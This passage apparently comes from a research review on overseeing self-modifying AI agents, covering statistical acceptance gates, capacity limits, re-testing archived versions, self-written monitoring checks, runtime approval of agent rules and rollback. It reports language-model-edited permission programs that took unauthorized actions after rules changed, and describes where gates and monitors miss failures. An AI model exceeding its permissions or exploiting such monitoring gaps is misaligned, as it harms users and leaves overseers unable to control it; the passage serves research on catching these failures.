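Repeated testing may eventually stop the system from improving. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of acceptances is finite if the total budget is finite and the strength of evidence each test can give in favour of a candidate has a fixed limit. Scrivens has a similar result about gates that classify changes. The practical importance is unclear because, for tests with up to 512 win-or-loss trials, the bound on the number of acceptances is 2⁵¹² × δ, far more than any system would reach.

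### Earlier and later approval rules

The same problem arose earlier in medical software. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) with approval protocols for prediction models that change after regulatory approval. Regulators often accept a new version if it is not much worse than the old one. If each version may be one point worse than its predecessor, ten approvals can lower performance by ten points, a decline known as bio-creep. The protocols limit bio-creep by comparing new versions with approved models and using data collected after each proposal. One protocol also limits the chance of ever making a bad approval, however long it runs. *Statistical Gödel Machines* therefore uses an existing idea, the total error budget, but it requires a strict improvement over the current incumbent and specifies how the test controls what the system installs.

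*PACE* (2026) drops the total budget and tests every candidate at the same risk. In its experiments, a correction across many tests was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement. Dropping the budget makes useful changes easier to accept, but the chance of at least one error can grow as the run continues.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds the method into a larger design called SEA. SEA keeps the language model fixed and changes the instructions and software around it. Its schedule is

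αₖ = δ/(3.39 × k × ln²(k+1)),

which gives the thousandth test about six times as much risk as δ/(k(k+1)) does. SEA also tries to allow for edits that change the conditions of their own evaluation, by subtracting a penalty for how far an edit shifts the distribution of rewards. Its gate then accepts an edit if the lower bound on the gain is above a small negative tolerance. Unless that tolerance is zero, small losses could accumulate as they do in bio-creep.

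Sengupta states that the separate statistical parts have proofs but that their combination has not been proved safe. SEA's results on SWE-bench do not help to show whether it is safe, because Sengupta left the gate for these edits out of the runs, as it took too long. In those runs, the full set of mechanisms raised solved tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another.

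Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, look at what a rewrite does to tasks the agent could already solve. An earlier version called the framework Safe Harness, where a harness is the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the contribution of previously failed tasks to the overall gain, and D the average size of the change on previously solved tasks. The rewrite is an improvement overall if

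L > (1 − Z) × D.

This holds even if every change on the solved tasks is for the worse. For example, if the agent fails 40% of its tasks and D is 0.05, the solved tasks can lower the overall score by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A rewrite that solves 10% of the failed tasks adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so it raises the overall score by at least 0.01. The gate estimates these quantities from samples and allows for error in each estimate. As in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, adding up the error risks gives a guarantee for the whole run.

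A strong agent can reach a point where this rule accepts nothing. If it fails 4% of its tasks, a rewrite can gain at most 0.04 on those, but with D capped at 0.05, the possible loss on the other tasks is 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that uses the candidate's measured losses instead of the largest permitted change. It can accept improvements beyond that point, but evaluation still takes more runs as the agent approaches a perfect score. They prove that in the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the minimum number of runs that any reliable method needs.

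In one experiment, three methods of generating rewrites produced 288 outputs for an agent that solves data-science problems. The gate had 48 validation tasks for each of four settings and adopted only two rewrites. On separate tasks, between 26% and 38.5% of each method's outputs appeared to meet the target for improvement. That target allowed large changes on solved tasks, so meeting it did not always mean an overall gain. But extra runs on a fixed set of tasks confirmed that at least one rejected rewrite was better than the version it would have replaced, by at least 5.5 percentage points. That rewrite had also done well in validation, but 48 tasks were too few to rule out luck.

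### When a system outgrows its evidence

All of these gates compare one candidate with one incumbent. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* instead examines agents that can keep enlarging the set of rules they choose from.

Suppose the tank's controller learns to predict whether demand will be high, using the sign of a polynomial in the time of day. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit to past data. With degree 9, it can match any pattern of high and low demand at ten different times, even one produced by chance. Its predictions for other times may then be worthless, even though each increase in degree improved the fit.

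The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way, which is 10 for polynomials of degree 9. Learning theory can guarantee that, with enough independent examples, the learner will probably come close to the best rule in the family, whatever process produces the examples. The main theorem states that this guarantee still holds after self-modification exactly when all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because an endless series of versions can include every possible rule even if each version contains only one fixed rule and so has a VC dimension of 0.

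The paper proposes two gates that a rewrite must pass. The first requires it to improve on validation data by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is the bound on sampling error and τ is a chosen margin. The second rejects any rewrite outside a family whose VC dimension is at most K. The bound on sampling error holds for every rule in that family at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of rewrites, provided the family and thresholds were fixed before anyone looked at the data. With high probability, each accepted rewrite lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has 10% and τ is 2%, the agent can accept at most ten rewrites.

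For n validation examples and a failure probability of δ, ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), ignoring a constant factor. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.10, so a candidate would have to improve by more than 20 percentage points. If a coding agent's predictions depend on up to 10 kilobytes of code that it can rewrite, the VC dimension could be as high as 80,000, and a benchmark with 500 tasks gives no useful bound.

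An agent that loses this guarantee may still generalise well, since large neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts, as the paper acknowledges. But if the agent keeps adding flexibility because its test scores rise, those scores alone are not enough evidence that it is still learning something general. The cap on flexibility, like any other gate, must also stay outside the agent's control.

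## Approved changes that become unsafe later

A gate tests a rewrite under present conditions, but those conditions may change while the approved version is running. Zhang and colleagues studied this with small programs that decide whether an agent may carry out an action, such as writing a file or using a tool. Each history in their experiments begins with a correct program, called the founder. In every generation, a language model edits one version of the program and proposes two new ones. A gate tests these along with the current version, called the incumbent, and the system picks one of the three to run. The language model never changes. The researchers usually instruct it to write a program that uses fewer resources, but never to weaken the permission checks.

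Each test is a series of requests mixed with events that can change the right answer, such as someone revoking a permission. The test environment keeps its own record of every protected action, so it records a violation even if the program omits it from its output. A fully correct program must also complete all permitted work, so refusing every request is not enough.

### A stored permission

The founder makes a full permission check before every action. One of the edited programs is an agent that stores its permission and checks again only when its access token's version changes. In its task, a full check takes 12 units, looking up the token's version takes 1, and the protected action takes 1.

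The table follows four requests under delegated permission, with costs in brackets. Somebody revokes the grant behind the token after the second request.

| Request | Grant | Token version | Founder | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In force | 7 | Checks and acts (13) | Checks, stores the answer and acts (14) |
| 2 | In force | 7 | Checks and acts (13) | Finds the same version and acts (2) |
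| 3 | Revoked | 7 | Checks and refuses (12) | Finds the same version and acts without permission (2) |
| 4 | Revoked | 7 | Checks and refuses (12) | Finds the same version and acts without permission (2) |

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 such histories, 24 with each of three language models. After four generations, they introduced rules that no earlier test had included, making permission depend on either a grant from someone else or the resource's security classification. All 72 founders still worked correctly. Of the 24 versions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced, 22 now took unauthorized actions, although each had passed every initial test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's versions took no unauthorized actions but often failed to do permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's versions stayed correct.

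GPT's versions may have failed most often because they relied most on stored answers. If so, a better optimiser may produce programs that depend on more unstated assumptions. In a separate experiment on user consent, GPT's programs cut costs by 75.8%, while Qwen's correct programs cut them by 25.1%.

### Re-testing what is already approved

Self-improving systems often keep an archive of earlier versions and their scores. Zhang and colleagues ran another 48 histories with the search software OpenEvolve and functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and introduced the new permission rules after eight edits. When the system chose programs by their stored scores, it kept running an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 histories. It was still running the same 22 programs after 100 edits, although the archive in each of those histories contained a correct program.

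In one case, the unsafe program came from the third edit and had a stored score of 0.108. It scored zero under the new tests. The archive already held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but the system had not compared them with the old program under the new rules. Once it re-tested the archive, it switched to the program from the thirteenth edit without needing new code.

Re-testing reduced the number of unsafe programs to zero on the main tests, which now covered the new rules. On independently written tests with more complicated event sequences, three of the 48 programs still failed, compared with 25 when the system used old scores. One of the three failing programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all requests. After a permission changed, a fresh check for request A updated the shared version number, so the program treated its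 old answer for request B as current. The main tests did not include this sequence.

An archive can supply the version that runs and the version that the language model edits next. In the 72 earlier histories, Zhang and colleagues tried re-testing for each purpose separately:

| Re-test before editing | Re-test before running | Unsafe at the end, main tests | Unsafe at the end, independent tests |
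|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Re-testing only the versions to be edited did not change the number of unsafe programs running at the end. Re-testing before running removed nearly all of them and required about 23% more tests per history.

### When every candidate fails

When a gate rejects a bad successor, the current version keeps running. This is sensible if the current version is good, but it may have failed the same tests. Many systems have no rule for this case, so it continues running by default.

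Zhang and colleagues studied this decision separately, starting with 42 programs that had already failed. GPT and Sonnet each proposed two repairs for every program. In 14 cases, the gate rejected both repairs and the incumbent. In all 14, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, and returning to the founder restored safety.

A longer experiment with 198 related histories showed that such failures can persist. After full testing began, the system ran an unsafe program in 346 generations. Each time, the gate had rejected the incumbent and both proposals, and the system kept running the incumbent. Better detection would not have helped, because the gate had already detected the failures. Qwen was the editor in 345 of the 346 generations, so a better editor would have made these cases rarer.

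The system could follow several rules when nothing passes:

| Rule | What runs next | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | The version that just failed | Violations continue |
| Restore the founder | The original program | It loses all improvements, and may itself break a new rule |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes the current tests | The system has to store and re-test old versions |
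| Pause | Nothing, until a version passes | Permitted work stops |

A system can't safely roll back to a version just because it passed earlier tests. When the permission rules changed, Zhang and colleagues looked in each of the 72 histories for the latest version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe and 15 made other mistakes.

Sometimes no earlier version is suitable. In 24 further histories, a new requirement for receipts invalidated every stored program, including the founder. The language model repaired the program in the first generation in 23 histories and in the second generation in the other. Pausing therefore prevented only one generation of unsafe operation, but it would prevent more if repairs took longer.

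Pausing also has to be safe. An agent that stops writing files usually does no harm, but if the tank's controller stops while the valve is open, the tank may overflow, so control has to pass to the verified fallback instead.

### Which version to edit next

The language model can edit a version other than the one that runs. Zhang and colleagues gave three weaker models the same 42 failed programs and the same reports of what went wrong. After six generations of editing the failed code, 14 programs were still unsafe, compared with one when the models edited the founder instead. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all the programs either way, so the choice of which version to edit seems to matter mainly for weaker models.

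A failed program can be hard to repair without losing its savings. One program stored a user's consent and checked its scope and expiry date, but not whether the user had since withdrawn it. Adding one comparison fixed this. In a test with four requests, however, the repaired program asked the user four times instead of once, and its cost rose from 16 to 50 units. Much of the earlier saving had come from skipping necessary checks.

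Safe programs can still use fewer resources than the founder. In their largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 histories per method for 12 generations. The first two methods in the table used partial tests for the first three generations and full tests afterwards.

| Method | Fully correct at the end | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
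| Block unauthorized actions at runtime | 253 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Use full tests from the start | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |
| Use validated rollback | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |

The runtime guard prevented every unauthorized action, but it could not make a program resume permitted work. The savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded them if each version handled only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, full testing from the start still reduced total cost by 37%.

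These results come from small tasks with a correct founder, a correct gate and clear rules. In a separate test with simulated airline and shop customer service, self-modification did not noticeably increase the number of unauthorized actions agents proposed. The experiments therefore show how a failure can persist, but not how often it happens in real systems. The researchers also announced each new rule and supplied tests for it, whereas in ordinary operation someone or something has to notice that the old tests are out of date.

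### Whether a program reports its own failure

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied programs that agents write and improve but that then run without a language model. Such a program can call the agent back only through checks the agent wrote into it. The researchers froze each program, changed its environment, and counted a failure when performance fell below half its original level. They recorded whether the checks raised an alarm and whether the agent could repair the program when called.

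With OpenAI's Codex as the author, the checks missed at least half of the failures in four of five settings:

| Setting | Failures the checks missed |
|---|---|
| The submarine game Seaquest | 52% |
| The arcade game Kangaroo | 55% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 64% |
| Daily reports from simulated apps (AppWorld) | 89% |
| The survival game Craftax | 0% (of 8 failures) |

In the video game Seaquest, a submarine has to rescue divers. One program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board by one. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, and rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero. The check raised no alarm because it applied only when the submarine reached a diver.

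A deadline for the next rescue would have exposed the failure. Codex wrote such checks once its instructions explained that it would be called back only if a check failed. All 16 Seaquest programs written with this explanation included a time limit for progress, and they missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% for 16 programs written without it. In AppWorld, the explanation reduced misses from 95% to zero. The explanation did not work for three models with downloadable weights, whose checks still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

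Without being told what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. Cao and colleagues used these results to simulate ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. The table gives the work completed as a share of what the program would have completed without the change.

| What calls the agent back | Seaquest | Online service |
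|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A monitor that learned what normal runs look like | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer, while keeping the program's own checks, would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in the online service. But each simulation allowed only one repair, and in Seaquest a false alarm from the checks often used it up before anything had changed.

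The learned monitor has a different weakness. It responds to any change, and in those two settings and Kangaroo it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program still worked after a change. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm when the program succeeds less than half as often as usual, missed only 7% to 9% of failures and raised far fewer unnecessary alarms. But this rule needs a visible measure of success. A program that writes a report may be unable to tell whether the report is correct, and an agent that acts on a revoked permission may also see no sign of failure.

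The exact miss rates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. AppWorld was the only setting where the margin of error ruled out a miss rate below 50%. The effect of the added explanation is more convincing because it appeared in two very different settings.

### Approving new rules while the agent works

An agent can also change its behaviour by writing instructions for its future self. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, describe a system that decides which of these instructions to keep. It works in four stages:

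1. Detect: the system scores the agent's progress after each turn and looks for a long stall or a sharp drop.
2. Notice: it records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. Heal: the agent reads the record and writes a new rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action".
4. Validate: the system tests the rule and decides whether it becomes permanent.

Validation replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where some part of the agent's work went well. Scores run from 0 to 1. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures, and no score may fall by 0.05 or more in any replayed case. The agent cannot edit the tests, the gate or the record of approvals.

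The replay gate approved 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 fixed the problem that prompted them but made a protected case worse, so a gate that tested only the original problem would have accepted them. The true number of harmful rules may well be higher, because each test included at most two protected cases.

Replay was impossible on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, because each test would have required rebuilding the whole task. The system instead checked whether the problem recurred in the next three sessions, without looking for side effects. This weaker test rejected none of the 70 rules proposed there.

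Rules that pass a check individually can still cause problems together. In one series of AppWorld tasks, an agent that wrote its own rules initially scored 0.017 higher than an ordinary agent. By the last quarter of the series, it scored 0.016 lower, and its average number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or the agent may have had trouble finding the relevant ones.

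The system also re-tests the whole set of rules on recorded failures, but this didn't catch the decline. The re-test checks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single recorded case, but the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. An operator could check for such a decline by occasionally running the agent without its accumulated rules and comparing the results.

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the system in 16 pairs of runs. The average score was higher with the system in all 16, but only two differences were statistically clear. The larger of these was an increase from 0.669 to 0.701. Total cost rose by 72%, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. The experiment did not include an agent that kept all its own rules without testing them first, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

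### Replacing the agent's source code

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite the software around its language model. MOSS collects conversations in which the agent did badly, and a separate coding agent diagnoses the problem, plans a fix and writes the code. MOSS also reviews the plan and the code. It then builds the new version and runs it on the failed tasks in isolated containers, which have no access to the live system or its users' data.

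If the results are good enough, MOSS asks the user for permission to install the new version. After switching to it, MOSS checks every five seconds that the program is running and responding. It confirms the new version after three successful checks in a row. If this doesn't happen within 90 seconds, MOSS restores the last version known to work.

In a MOSS trial with the open-source assistant OpenClaw, one round of changes raised the average score on four tasks from 0.25 to 0.61. The fix added 177 lines, mostly to improve how the agent handled results from its tools. The evidence is limited because MOSS used the same four tasks to design and measure the fix, and did not check for side effects on other tasks. Approval for installation was automatic, so the trial did not test whether users can judge a proposed change.

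The health checks can detect a version that crashes, but not one that does the wrong thing without crashing. An agent with an outdated stored permission would pass these checks. After MOSS confirms a version, mistakes no longer trigger the automatic rollback. The user or a regular scan of conversations has to find them and start another round of changes.

### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not undo what the failed version has already done. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as both returning to a saved state and compensating for actions already taken, for example by refunding a payment. Compensation is not always possible. An agent that publishes a confidential file can delete it, but people who have read the file still know what it said. *Can You Undo It?* (2026)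 does not count restoring a file as undoing a disclosure.

Such recovery methods are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

Rollback can also cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, and the operator then restores a state saved before the payment. The agent has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. Services often detect duplicate requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) reports that language-model agents produce different requests after a restore, so a service may not recognize the duplicate. It proposes keeping a separate log of irreversible actions and using another language model to compare new requests with the log.

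A rollback can restore a permission that somebody has since revoked, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The rollback then causes the same stored-permission failure. Permissions and records of past payments should therefore stay outside the state that a rollback restores.

MOSS keeps users' conversations, memory and credentials separate from the program, so they survive both updates and rollbacks. But if a faulty version damages this data, rolling back the program does not repair it.

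An operator could restrict each new version to easily reversed actions until it has run successfully for some time. This would limit the harm from mistakes that appear early. It would not have prevented the stored-permission failure, because that program worked correctly until the service changed its rules.
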